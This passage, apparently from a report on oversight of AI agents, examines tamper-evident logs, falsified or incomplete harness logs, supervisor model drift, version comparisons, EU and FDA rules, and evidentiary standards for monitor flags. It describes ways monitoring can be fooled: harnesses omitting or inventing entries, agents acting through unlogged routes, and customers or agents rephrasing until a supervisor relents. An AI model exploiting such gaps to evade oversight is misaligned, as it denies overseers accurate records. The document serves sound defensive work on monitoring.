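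The best-known use of Merkle trees in logging is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, includes an example with seven records. In the diagram below, the letters are hashes and the numbers are records.

```
              root
           /        \
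         k            l
       /   \        /   \
      g     h      i     j
     / \   / \    / \    |
    a   b c   d  e   f   |
    |   | |   |  |   |   |
    1   2 3   4  5   6   7
```

To prove that record 4 is in the log, the operator supplies the record and the hashes c, g and l. The verifier hashes record 4 to get d, combines c and d to get h, combines g and h to get k, and combines k and l to get the root. If the result matches the root that the operator signed, record 4 is in the log. The verifier does not need to read any other records.

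A log of a million records needs 20 levels of pairing, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A proof therefore contains at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a hash chain, the verifier might need a million hashes, or 32 megabytes.

A second kind of proof shows that records have been added to the log without changing or removing earlier ones. If an auditor kept the root k from when the log held four records, the operator only has to supply l, the hash covering the later records. If k and l combine to give today's root, the first four records are unchanged. Starting from three records, the proof needs four hashes. Hashes c and g reproduce the old root, and together with d and l they give the new one. For a log of a million records, this kind of proof never needs more than 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

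Both proofs depend on everyone having the same root. An operator could keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to customers. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not prevent this, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that outsiders exchange the signed roots they receive and demand proof that all of them belong to one history. This requires at least one honest auditor and outsiders who check the log regularly.

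*Right to History* (2026) applies the same kind of log to the actions of AI agents. Certificate Transparency works partly because website owners have a reason to watch for certificates they did not request. A company could give its customers a similar role by sending them a signed receipt for each of their conversations that its supervisor checked. A customer with a complaint could then demand proof that the conversation's entry is still in the log. If the company could not provide that proof, the receipt would be evidence against it.

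### False entries and missing entries

An intact hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the operator committed to it, but the entry may have been false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls and writes its log. They added a hash chain to the log and then made the harness falsify entries as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

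Logs can be unintentionally incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, SWE-agent discarded replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs. A supervisor that relied on those logs would have judged an incomplete account, and its own tamper-evident record would have preserved that mistake.

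Tampering is hard to detect by reading a log carefully without a second source to check it against. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each and tested whether three language models could detect the tampering. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered logs, fewer than any of the models did, and 10% of the originals.

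A separate record written outside the harness worked much better. One part logs every message between the harness and the model, and another logs the processes the harness starts and the files it changes. Anything that appears only in the outside record may have been omitted from the harness's log, and anything that appears only in the harness's log may have been invented. Comparing the two exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered logs (95% interval 90% to 99%) and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

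The comparison may need to be adjusted before it is used on new log formats. In an earlier test with five formats, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs with the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, and one after they added more. All the tasks were also short, lasting seven minutes or less.

Outside records of this kind seem to be rare. Dai and colleagues used language models to examine 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. People did not recheck this particular finding. An operator that controls the outside record could also falsify it, so the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the outside record. This check is not possible for a company that runs its own model, because no separate provider holds copies of its calls.

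Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that examining a log alone cannot establish that it is complete. If an agent sends three permitted emails in a month and logs them all, the log is identical to one from a month in which the agent also sent a fourth, prohibited email that was never logged. Signatures and hash chains cannot reveal the omission, because neither log has been altered. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

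Operators can narrow this gap in several ways. The simplest is to number each conversation early, for example when it arrives at the network gateway. If number 48,212 is then absent from the supervisor's log, a conversation is missing. If the log assigns the numbers itself, the sequence won't reveal a conversation that never reached the log, though it can still reveal later deletions.

Comparing the log with records from outside the deployed system can find items that never received a number. For the refund agent, the payment processor's records are the obvious choice. If the processor paid 1,204 refunds in September and the supervisor's log covers 1,197 of them, the supervisor either missed seven refunds or failed to log them. Each logged refund should also be checked against the payments, because one with no matching payment may be an error or made up. But payment records cannot reveal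 a conversation in which the agent promised a refund that nobody paid.

A mismatch between an agent's log and another record does not prove wrongdoing. In Zhao's invented example, the agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would leave the question undecided until another record shows who sent it. One confirmed breach disproves a claim that every email followed the rules, but supporting that claim requires records from a point that every email must pass through.

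### Privacy and deletion

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, but removing an entry breaks a hash chain. Designers can avoid much of this conflict by keeping the encrypted conversation in ordinary storage and putting only a hash of the conversation in the permanent chain entry.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks whether AI agents have permission to act, similarly clears the encrypted content of an entry after a set period, keeps the rest of the entry, and adds a new entry to record the clearance. The chain still passes its check because it covers a hash of the content, not the encrypted text. A reader could still establish that a supervisor flagged a conversation at 10:02, but not what the customer wrote.

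A hash can sometimes reveal the content it is meant to hide. Anyone with the hash of a ten-digit phone number can hash all ten billion possibilities until one matches. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing it prevents this, as long as the operator deletes that value along with the content. Customer numbers and exact times left in the entry may also identify someone. Whether the remaining entry still counts as personal data is a legal question.

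Operators can also limit what each reviewer sees. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme encrypts every entry under a different key, so the trusted computer can give a reviewer the keys to certain entries without letting them read the others or alter any. With Crosby and Wallach's log, operators can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that they deleted no others.

Experts cannot re-examine an erased conversation, so they need to label their samples before the deletion date. A company might also erase conversations in which its supervisor had missed a failure and cite privacy as the reason. Fixing the deletion schedule in advance and logging every erasure would make such selective deletion easier to spot.

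### EU law and technical standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. These include certain products and uses in areas such as employment and credit. The fuller text in Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the supplier monitor the system after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

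A supervisor's flags would be useful for all three purposes, but Article 12 does not mention automated supervisors. It lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must record at least the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

As adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require suppliers and professional users of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. A complaint could easily arrive later, so the legal minimum may be too short for a company that wants to defend its supervisor's decisions.

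According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the EU AI Act's logging requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

None of the three articles uses the term "tamper-evident". *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that Article 12 "in practice" means append-only, tamper-evident records. This is an interpretation, and the post also points readers to an open-source tool that produces such records. A stronger argument than this legal one is that outsiders have little reason to believe an ordinary log that can be edited.

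Technical standards may eventually make the duty more precise. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) identifies two that support Article 12, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. Neither was final in late September 2026. Zhao reports that the international standard had reached its final-draft stage and that the European one was awaiting approval. The public enquiry on the European draft closed on 27 July, according to the Serbian standards body ISS (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

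The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a draft on identity management for AI agents that requires audit records to be tamper-evident. The draft is not legally binding. Zhao points out that its list of minimum fields includes the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore contain every field on the list, pass every integrity check and still not show who received a confidential file.

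## What should happen when the supervisor itself is changed?

If version RS-14 of a supervisor judged September's conversations and RS-15 judged October's, a rise in flags could mean that the deployed system got worse or that the new version flags more readily. To tell which, an operator has to know everything that makes up a version, because a change to any part can alter the verdicts.

| Part | How a change can alter verdicts |
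|---|---|
| Model snapshot | A newer release may give the same conversation a higher or lower risk score |
| Instructions and rubric | An added example may make the model stricter on similar cases and laxer on others |
| Threshold | Lowering it from 0.60 to 0.50 flags every item that scores between the two |
| Tools | An order lookup that starts returning only the last 30 days hides earlier refunds |
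| Reference documents | A new refund policy may permit what the old one forbade |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature, which adds randomness, makes repeated verdicts differ more |
| Routing | At busy times, a gateway may send some items to a smaller model |
| Surrounding code | A program that cannot read the model's reply may record a default verdict |

The code around a supervisor model can also affect its measured accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of language-model judges debated before giving a final verdict. One pair's final verdicts were 32 percentage points more accurate than its first ones. But whenever the program could not read a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for answer A, and it did not log how often this happened, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the debate.

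### Changes that leave the supervisor's files untouched

An operator that rents a model usually calls it by name, and the provider may be able to point that name at a new snapshot. The supervisor's files would stay the same, and so would the hash of its configuration in the log, because the hash covers the model's name and not its weights. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes the same problem in consumer health chatbots, whose model versions, hidden instructions, routing and safety classifiers may change without notice.

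One way to detect a silent update is to keep a fixed set of items with human labels and have the current supervisor judge them again at regular intervals. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) calls these items anchors. The items and labels never change, so a lasting shift in the supervisor's scores must come from the supervisor.

Checking repeatedly for a change makes false alarms more likely. A common method runs a test at the 5% level after every new item, and in Li's experiments it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. His alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If the judge has not changed, the bets make no profit on average, so the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge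 in all 60 runs. With a stricter prompt, it was right in 110 of 120 runs.

Anchors cannot reveal a problem that starts with the deployed system. Suppose an update leads a refund agent to offer store credit as well as cash, and half of its breaches now involve credit. If the supervisor catches 90% of cash breaches but only 30% of credit breaches, its sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%. The supervisor's verdicts on the old anchors stay the same, and the falling flag rate looks like an improvement. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this loss of agreement with people "judge drift" and stress that it can happen when only the stream of cases has changed.

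### A false trend

Suppose a deployed system's true failure rate stays at 2%, and the operator replaces version 1 of the supervisor with version 2. For every 100,000 items, 2,000 of them failures, the two versions give these results:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | 99% | 98% |
| Failures flagged | 1,400 | 1,800 |
| Acceptable items flagged | 980 | 1,960 |
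| Flag rate | 2.4% | 3.8% |

The flag rate rises by 58% although the deployed system has not changed. Of the 1,380 extra flags, 400 are failures that version 1 would have missed and 980 are false. Correcting each version's flag rate with that version's sensitivity and specificity gives an estimated failure rate of 2% for both. Correcting version 2's flag rate with version 1's error rates would give 4%, and the company would report that failures had doubled.

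Changing the supervisor's version can also hide a real rise in failures. If the operator went back from version 2 to version 1 just as the true failure rate doubled to 4%, the flag rate would stay at 3.8%.

Something similar happens with real models. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score on the same essays by 133 points. A school that made this switch between two years would have seen scores fall steeply even if its students wrote just as well. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores removed the drop on average, though any one school could still expect an error of up to about 13 points either way.

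Three of the five model changes in the study made the scores stricter, and two made them more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, also found shifts in both directions, so an operator cannot assume that a newer model will be stricter. In their most serious case, Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as a judge of research proposals and gave 93% of them the same score, though it still wrote a specific explanation for each. The same version could tell good from bad in code review, so a test on code would not have revealed the problem. Rewording the instructions restored part of the spread in version 3.2's scores but made no difference to version 3.1, so instructions tuned for one model need testing again with the next.

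Zhang and Yang recommend different remedies depending on how the supervisor's scores have changed. If all scores have moved together, the operator can recalibrate. If the ranking of items has changed, a new threshold cannot restore the old verdicts, so the operator should rescore everything or keep the old version. If the new version's scores no longer separate good items from bad, the operator should not use it. Zhang and Yang propose about 200 calls on labelled anchors to identify the kind of change.

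An audit this small may identify the type of change but underestimate its size. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the two models placed 12.5% of the 48 anchors on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of the larger pool. Recalibration reduced disagreement in the larger pool to 19%. Zhang and Yang also set the audit's thresholds after seeing most of their data, so only two later pairs of models provide an independent test.

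### Comparing the old version with the new

Before testing a new version of the supervisor, the operator should freeze it and decide what result would justify releasing it. The current and new versions then judge two sets of labelled items. One set stays fixed so that results can be compared across releases, and the other comes from recent traffic to show how each version handles what the deployed system does now.

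Overall accuracy can mislead an operator choosing between versions, because it depends on how common failures are in the data. In the example above, version 2 is more accurate than version 1 on a test set that is half failures (94% against 84.5%), but less accurate on live traffic (97.8% against 98.4%). The operator should therefore compare the versions separately on failures and on acceptable items, then decide whether catching 400 more failures is worth 980 more false flags.

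Because both versions judge the same items, the comparison should be paired. In this example, two versions judge 500 labelled items:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 434 | 6 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 42 |

McNemar's test ignores the 476 items on which both versions were right or both wrong. If the versions were equally good, the other 24 should split about evenly. With a correction for small counts, the statistic is

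(|18 − 6| − 1)² / (18 + 6) = 121 / 24 = 5.04

which gives a p-value of about 0.025. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 40 tests. The new version's advantage is 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 4.3. An analyst who treated the results as two unrelated samples, with 440 and 452 right answers, would get a p-value of about 0.22 and miss the improvement.

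Operators who test many versions need a stricter standard of evidence, just as they do when testing many types of failure. Yang and colleagues ran 18 comparisons between neighbouring models and adjusted for the number of tests. Only two showed a clear gain, both from replacing a very small model with a somewhat larger one. The nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed no clear gain, even before the adjustment. An upgrade can therefore make an operator's new figures incomparable with its old ones without making the supervisor measurably more accurate.

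**Severe failures need their own check.** Suppose the 500 items include 20 severe failures. The old version caught 18 of them and the new one catches 13, having lost five and gained none. Those five are among the six items that only the old version got right, so the new version is still significantly better overall, but its sensitivity to severe failures has dropped from 90% to 65%. McNemar's test on the severe failures alone gives an exact p-value of 0.06, which could be misread as permission to release the new version. With so few severe cases, an expert should examine every one that only the old version caught, and the operator should collect more severe cases before deciding.

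### Release, rollback and joining the two series

The next step is to run the new version alongside the old one on live traffic, with only the old version's verdicts taking effect. Experts can then determine which version is right more often by labelling only the items on which the two disagree, or a random sample of those items. These labels cannot be used to calculate either version's sensitivity, because they leave out the failures that both versions missed.

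A parallel run also cannot show how the deployed system will respond to the new verdicts. A coding agent looks for another approach when it is blocked, so a stricter supervisor may change the actions it later has to judge. A staged release can reveal these changes. The operator might use the new version for a random 1% of conversations, then 10%, then all of them, without switching versions partway through a conversation.

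Each stage needs a stopping rule set in advance. If the parallel run gave a flag rate of 3.8%, then 10,000 conversations should produce about 376 flags, and the count would rarely fall below 339 or rise above 413 by chance. A count outside that range is a reason to pause and investigate, as is any severe failure that the old version would have caught.

Rollback means restoring every part of the old version, because the old instructions with the new model would be a third, untested version. It is possible only if the old model is still available. During Sunkavalli's study, a provider restricted one of the twelve models as "legacy", and the model then refused all 12 essays in a routine check. An operator that relies on a rented model should find out its retirement date and test the replacement while both are running. After a rollback, the items that the faulty version passed need judging again,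 and the version recorded with each verdict identifies them.

To compare figures from before and after the change, the operator can run the new version on a random sample of old items. Suppose the new version flags 3.8% of October's conversations. If it also flags about 3.8% of a random sample of 10,000 conversations from September, with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points, there is no sign that the rate rose between the two months.

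A fixed conversion factor is no substitute. In the false-trend example, version 2 flags 1.58 times as many items as version 1 when the failure rate is 2%, but would flag only 1.37 times as many at 10%. A conversion also can't recover individual verdicts. In two of Zhang and Yang's model changes, a straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores moved. The operator should therefore record the new verdicts alongside the old ones, without replacing them. The operator also has to draw the sample before deleting the old conversations.

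### How test sets wear out

A test set becomes less informative each time developers use its results to choose between versions. One method that Kleinkop and colleagues tested has a model write twelve new rubrics, then scores these and the current rubric on the same batch of items and keeps the best. If all thirteen had a true sensitivity of 80% and their errors were independent, the best score on 100 known failures would average about 87% by luck alone. Their errors would probably overlap, which would shrink this effect but not remove it.

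Test items can also leak. Developers may copy a memorable failure into the supervisor's instructions as an example, or a published item may end up in a later model's training data. Zhang and Yang found that the newer of two Qwen models recognised 29% of their research proposals and the older one 12%. This is a reason to keep some test items private, although recognition does not prove that a proposal was in the training data.

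Operators can keep their labelled items useful for longer by dividing them. Developers can use one part freely, while a second part stays sealed until a release decision, when somebody outside the development team runs the test. After a few releases, the sealed items can move to the development set and be replaced with new ones. The anchors for detecting silent updates should stay fixed, and developers should never tune the supervisor on them.

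### When people's criteria shift

The people who supply new labels may also change their minds about what counts as a failure. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers grade a language model's outputs while a tool turned their criteria into automatic checks. The researchers named the problem "criteria drift". Some participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants first rejected any list of names that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided that it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns.

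One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent labels can hide a change of mind. Shankar and colleagues doubt that people would settle on fixed criteria if given more time, because they adapt their criteria to the outputs they see. If so, an update to the deployed system can change the standard for judging outputs as well as the supervisor's error rates.

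A later paper, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), found similar shifts among experts and lay users, but raises the question of whether they reflect a real change in standards or a response to the particular outputs shown. Some themes became less prominent once people saw concrete examples. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts in teaching made their criteria more descriptive as they reviewed a judge's ratings. The developers later took over some of the grading to save time, confident that they knew how the experts would apply the criteria. Changing who grades in this way can alter the labels even if the written criteria stay the same.

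Operators can measure shifts in reviewers' standards by mixing some old items into each new batch without telling the reviewers which items are old. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used control items similarly, to tell whether ratings changed between two rounds of human rating because the ideas were better or because the raters' standards had changed. If reviewers now reverse 8% of their earlier labels, comparing the supervisor's old and new scores would mix the supervisor's errors with the reviewers' errors. The operator should then settle the wording of the rule, give it a new version number and relabel the affected test items.

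When a rule changes, rewriting the supervisor's instructions may not be enough. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the rubrics for 1,000 health conversations but left the answers unchanged, so the judge should have reversed every verdict. It reversed 16.8% of its verdicts on one model's answers and 32.2% on another's. Some of the reversed rubrics may have been faulty, because a language model wrote them and people checked them only informally. Even so, after a rule change the operator should test the supervisor on items whose correct verdict has changed.

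### The precedent from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes to AI before they happen. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with its application to market a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

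- a description of the specific modifications that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, validating and implementing them, which covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA's August 2025 edition, which is not binding, keeps this structure and applies to AI-enabled devices in all three of the agency's main review routes. A plan should contain a limited number of specific modifications and state whether the manufacturer will make them manually or automatically (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). The manufacturer must follow the plan exactly, and a change outside it can require a new application, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

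A plan for the refund supervisor might allow staff to set the threshold anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70 and add up to 20 examples to the instructions. It would name the test set, the lowest acceptable sensitivity and the person who can order a rollback. Switching models or changing the refund policy would fall outside the plan and require a full review. The main benefit is that the company sets the pass mark before it sees the results.

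The analogy has limits. The FDA can refuse a plan, but a company that writes one for its own supervisor may be accountable to nobody unless it submits the plan to an auditor or customer. An unannounced update by a model provider is not a planned modification, so the approach works best when the operator can pin the model version. Supervisors that look for deliberate misuse may also need an urgent fix for an attack that nobody anticipated when the plan was written.

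RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that even among makers of AI-enabled medical devices, most were not using the plans in a study covering 2023 to 2025. The FDA's system is therefore a better guide to what a plan should contain than to how well plans work.

### When to test again

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that evidence about AI agents needs refreshing after deployment, because their behaviour can drift with updates, memory and changing workflows. Researchers have given this little attention. Of the 262 papers in their review, 105 deal mainly with agents' behaviour and only 14 with whether evidence stays valid over time. For a supervisor, the problems above suggest these triggers:

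| Trigger | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| A part of the supervisor version changes | Run the paired comparison and staged release |
| Anchor scores move without a known change | Find the cause, and treat verdicts since the last good check as a separate version |
| The deployed system gets a new model, tool or task | Label fresh items and measure the error rates again |
| The written rule changes | Relabel the affected test items, then test the supervisor |
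| The mix of languages, users or lengths shifts | Label more items from the groups that have grown |
| Somebody reports a severe failure that the supervisor missed | Search for similar cases and add variants to the tests |
| Six months pass without any of these | Label a fresh sample anyway |

The six-month period is a judgement, and a supervisor that guards against serious harm may need a shorter one. The regular check needs enough items to detect the smallest change that matters. In Sunkavalli's study, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five model changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. A supervisor that returns only a yes or no gives less information per item, so its check will usually need more items.

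### Frozen or up to date?

A frozen supervisor gives figures that can be compared over time while the deployed system, its users and the rule stay much the same. As these change, the supervisor misses more of the new failures, and its steady figures become misleading. Updating it frequently helps it keep up but leaves little time to measure each version. In experiments by Kleinkop and colleagues, automatic updates could restore agreement with people after an artificial shift in the data. But the schedule allowed up to seven versions of the instructions in a stream of 500 items, and no method or timing worked best in every case. The experiments also provided a human reference score for every item immediately, which an operator would rarely have.

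Less frequent releases are cheaper to check. At $5 a label, 500 fresh items cost $2,500, so labels would cost $130,000 a year for weekly releases and $10,000 for quarterly ones. Grouping routine changes into a quarterly release also leaves fewer points where earlier and later figures can't be compared directly. For an urgent fix, the operator can run both versions until the full comparison is complete, flagging an item if either version flags it. This keeps everything the old version would have caught but produces more false flags.

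An operator can also update the working supervisor while keeping a frozen version purely for measurement. For a chatbot that gives a million answers a day, running the frozen version on a random 1% at one cent each would cost $100 a day. An open-weight model suits this role because the operator can keep a copy that no provider can change or withdraw. The frozen version's error rates can still shift when the deployed system changes, so experts need to label some of the sampled answers from time to time.

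## What must be proved before a supervisor's findings are relied on?

How much proof a finding needs depends on how it will be used. A wrong flag that only puts a conversation in a reviewer's queue wastes five minutes of the reviewer's time. If a company treats the same flag as proof of a breach, a supplier can lose money or an employee can lose a job. The table gives the minimum for five uses. Entries marked "law" come from EU legislation or US court rules, and the rest are inferences from the ways supervisors fail.

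| Use | Errors | Independence | Records and version | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases for review | Flagged items contain failures much more often than a random draw | Experts also read unflagged items, chosen without the supervisor's help | Version recorded with each verdict | The operator, for its own purposes |
| Publishing a failure rate | Both error rates, or a random sample with expert labels, and an interval | Labels from people with no stake in the result | Complete log to sample from; separate figures for each version | Whoever publishes the rate |
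| Blocking automatically | Precision on live traffic high enough to justify the wrongful blocks | The deployed system cannot alter the supervisor or switch it off | Input and verdict kept for appeals; a tested version, with rollback | The operator |
| Showing compliance | Error rates for the legal duty, not just for a company rule | Outside test of the error rates | Automatic logs (law); history of changes | Mostly the system's supplier (law) |
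| Penalties or liability | Chance that this particular finding is right; a reliable method (law) | Test by someone who gains from neither outcome | The original item, unaltered, and the exact version that judged it | In US federal courts, the party offering the finding (law) |

### When acting on a flag pays

Let p be the chance that a flag is right, M the cost of a missed failure and W the cost of a wrongful block. Letting a flagged item through costs pM on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)W. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

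p > W / (M + W)

If a missed failure is 20 times as harmful as a wrongful block, blocking is worthwhile only when the probability p that a flag is right is above 1/21, or 4.8%. Human review has a lower threshold. If a review always catches the failure and its burden is a tenth of the harm of a wrongful block, it is worthwhile when 20p is greater than 0.1, or p is above 0.5%.

The supervisor that checked a million outputs raised 10,089 flags, of which 90 were real, so its precision was 0.9%. At these prices, its flags justify review but not blocking:

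| Response to the flags | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 90 × 20 | 1,800 |
| Block every flagged item | 9,999 × 1 | 9,999 |
| Review every flagged item | 10,089 × 0.1 | 1,009 |

The 4.8% threshold compares blocking with doing nothing. If a person can review the item in time, blocking is better than review only when p, the probability that the flag is right, is above 90%. When p is between 4.8% and 90%, automatic blocking makes sense mainly for actions that cannot wait, such as deleting a database. Where a short delay does little harm, the operator can hold the action until a reviewer has seen it.

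Reviewers also miss failures. If they recognise only half of those they see, the precision needed to justify review doubles to 1%, and reviewing flags with 0.9% precision costs slightly more than ignoring them.

Precision averaged over all flags can hide many that are not worth reviewing. Suppose the 400 highest-scoring flags include 60 of the 90 failures. Those flags are right 15% of the time, but the other 9,689 are right only 0.3% of the time, which is below the threshold for review. Reviewing only the top 400 would reduce the total cost from 1,009 to 640, including 600 for the 30 failures that would be missed. Whether an operator should accept missing those 30 depends on what the failures are.

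### Harms that resist pricing

One of the suicidal users of the Parkinson's chatbot received no crisis contacts. Nobody can give a defensible value of M for that failure. If M is a million times W, the formula sets the threshold for blocking at a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and the chatbot would refuse almost everyone, including people who need its help.

For harms like this, an operator can set a requirement instead of a price. It might require a trained person to see every message flagged for suicidal intent within 15 minutes of the flag, and then find the staff to do it. Working the formula backwards can still show the price a decision implies. An operator that refuses to spend $5 reviewing a flag with a one-in-1,000 chance of being right is treating the failure as costing less than $5,000, and managers who see that figure may change their minds.

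The formula also adds up costs that fall on different people. Refusing a valid refund may cost the company very little but leave the customer unable to pay a bill. False flags may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose a supervisor wrongly flags 100 of 100,000 conversations, and half of those flags fall on the 5% of customers who write in a second language. Those customers face a false flag rate of 1%, about 19 times the rate for everyone else. The average cost is the same as if the flags were spread evenly, but the treatment is unfair and may be unlawful. The operator therefore needs to measure specificity for each group.

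### One evidence file, five uses

The invented refund supervisor caught 285 of 300 planted breaches, a sensitivity of 95% (95% interval about 92% to 97%). In September it flagged 130 of 100,000 text chats, and 30 of those 130 contained real breaches. Experts read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged chats and found no breaches. This evidence is more than enough to support some uses of the supervisor's findings, but it gives almost no support for others.

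**Sorting cases for review.** Reading the 130 flagged chats takes about 11 hours and finds 30 breaches. Reading 130 chats drawn at random would probably find none, even if the supervisor missed 300 other breaches, which the sample of 1,000 cannot rule out. The company can therefore start using the flags immediately to choose which chats to review. It should keep sampling unflagged chats to find breaches the supervisor misses.

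**Publishing a failure rate.** If planted breaches are as hard to spot as real ones, the 30 confirmed breaches imply about 32 in total, or 0.03% of chats. But if the supervisor missed 300, the rate would be 0.33% and its sensitivity on live traffic only 9%. An honest statement would give 30 as the minimum and say that the true number could be as high as about 330. To lower the upper estimate of misses from 300 to about 30, experts would have to read nearly 10,000 unflagged chats and find no breaches. At $5 per chat, that would cost about $50,000.

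Automatic blocking would beat doing nothing at any precision above 4.8% if a breach cost 20 times as much as a wrongful refusal. The flags' precision is 23%, but that cost ratio is hard to justify for refunds. With 100 false flags and 30 real ones, blocking is better only if a breach costs at least 3.3 times as much as a wrongful refusal. If a breach costs $60 and a wrongful refusal $15, blocking would cost $1,500 and doing nothing $1,800. But the 95% interval for the precision runs from 17% to 31%, and at 17% a breach would have to cost about 5 times as much, so it is unclear whether blocking is better. Review would cost $650, less than either. The file also has no evidence about what customers do after a refusal, and some may rephrase their request until the supervisor lets it through.

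**Showing compliance.** The main gap here is in the supervisor's rule, which targets refunds that are too generous, whereas consumer law mostly concerns refunds that a company wrongly refuses. Catching 95% of breaches of company policy is no evidence that the policy is lawful, or that the agent grants every refund it should. The company would need a rule based on the legal duty, with its own set of known failures to test against. It would also need to test phone calls and languages other than English, which the existing tests left out.

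**Penalties and liability.** Suppose the company's contract entitles it to $200 from the agent's supplier for every breach. A claim for all 130 flags would total $26,000, including $20,000 for chats in which the agent did nothing wrong. A civil court usually requires proof that a breach is more likely than not, and a flag that is right 23% of the time falls well short of that. The company therefore needs an expert to confirm each breach from the original chat, or it has to add other evidence.

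The strength of a flag as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false flag rate. Here, a flag multiplies the odds of a breach by 0.95 / 0.001, or 950. With a base rate of 0.03%, the chance that a flagged chat is a breach (the precision) is roughly 23%. If payment records first narrowed the search to large refunds, of which 1% were breaches, a flag would raise the chance to about 91%. This assumes that the supervisor's error rates are the same for large refunds as for other chats, which the company would have to test.

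A company publishing its own failure rate gains when its supervisor misses breaches, but a company using a supervisor's findings to claim money gains when the supervisor flags too much. A tester who is independent enough for one of these purposes may have a stake in the other.

### American courts and the error rate

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested what a judge might consider:

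- whether people can test the method, and have done so
- peer review and publication
- the known or potential error rate
- standards that control how people use the method
- general acceptance in the relevant field

The Court set no maximum error rate, and a method can be admissible without satisfying every factor. The refund supervisor would do fairly well on the testing factor, because its developers measured it on 300 known breaches, and version control would help show that standards govern its use. The supervisor has not been peer reviewed, and its error rate is known only for planted breaches in English, so the supplier's lawyers would ask how it performs on the disputed chats.

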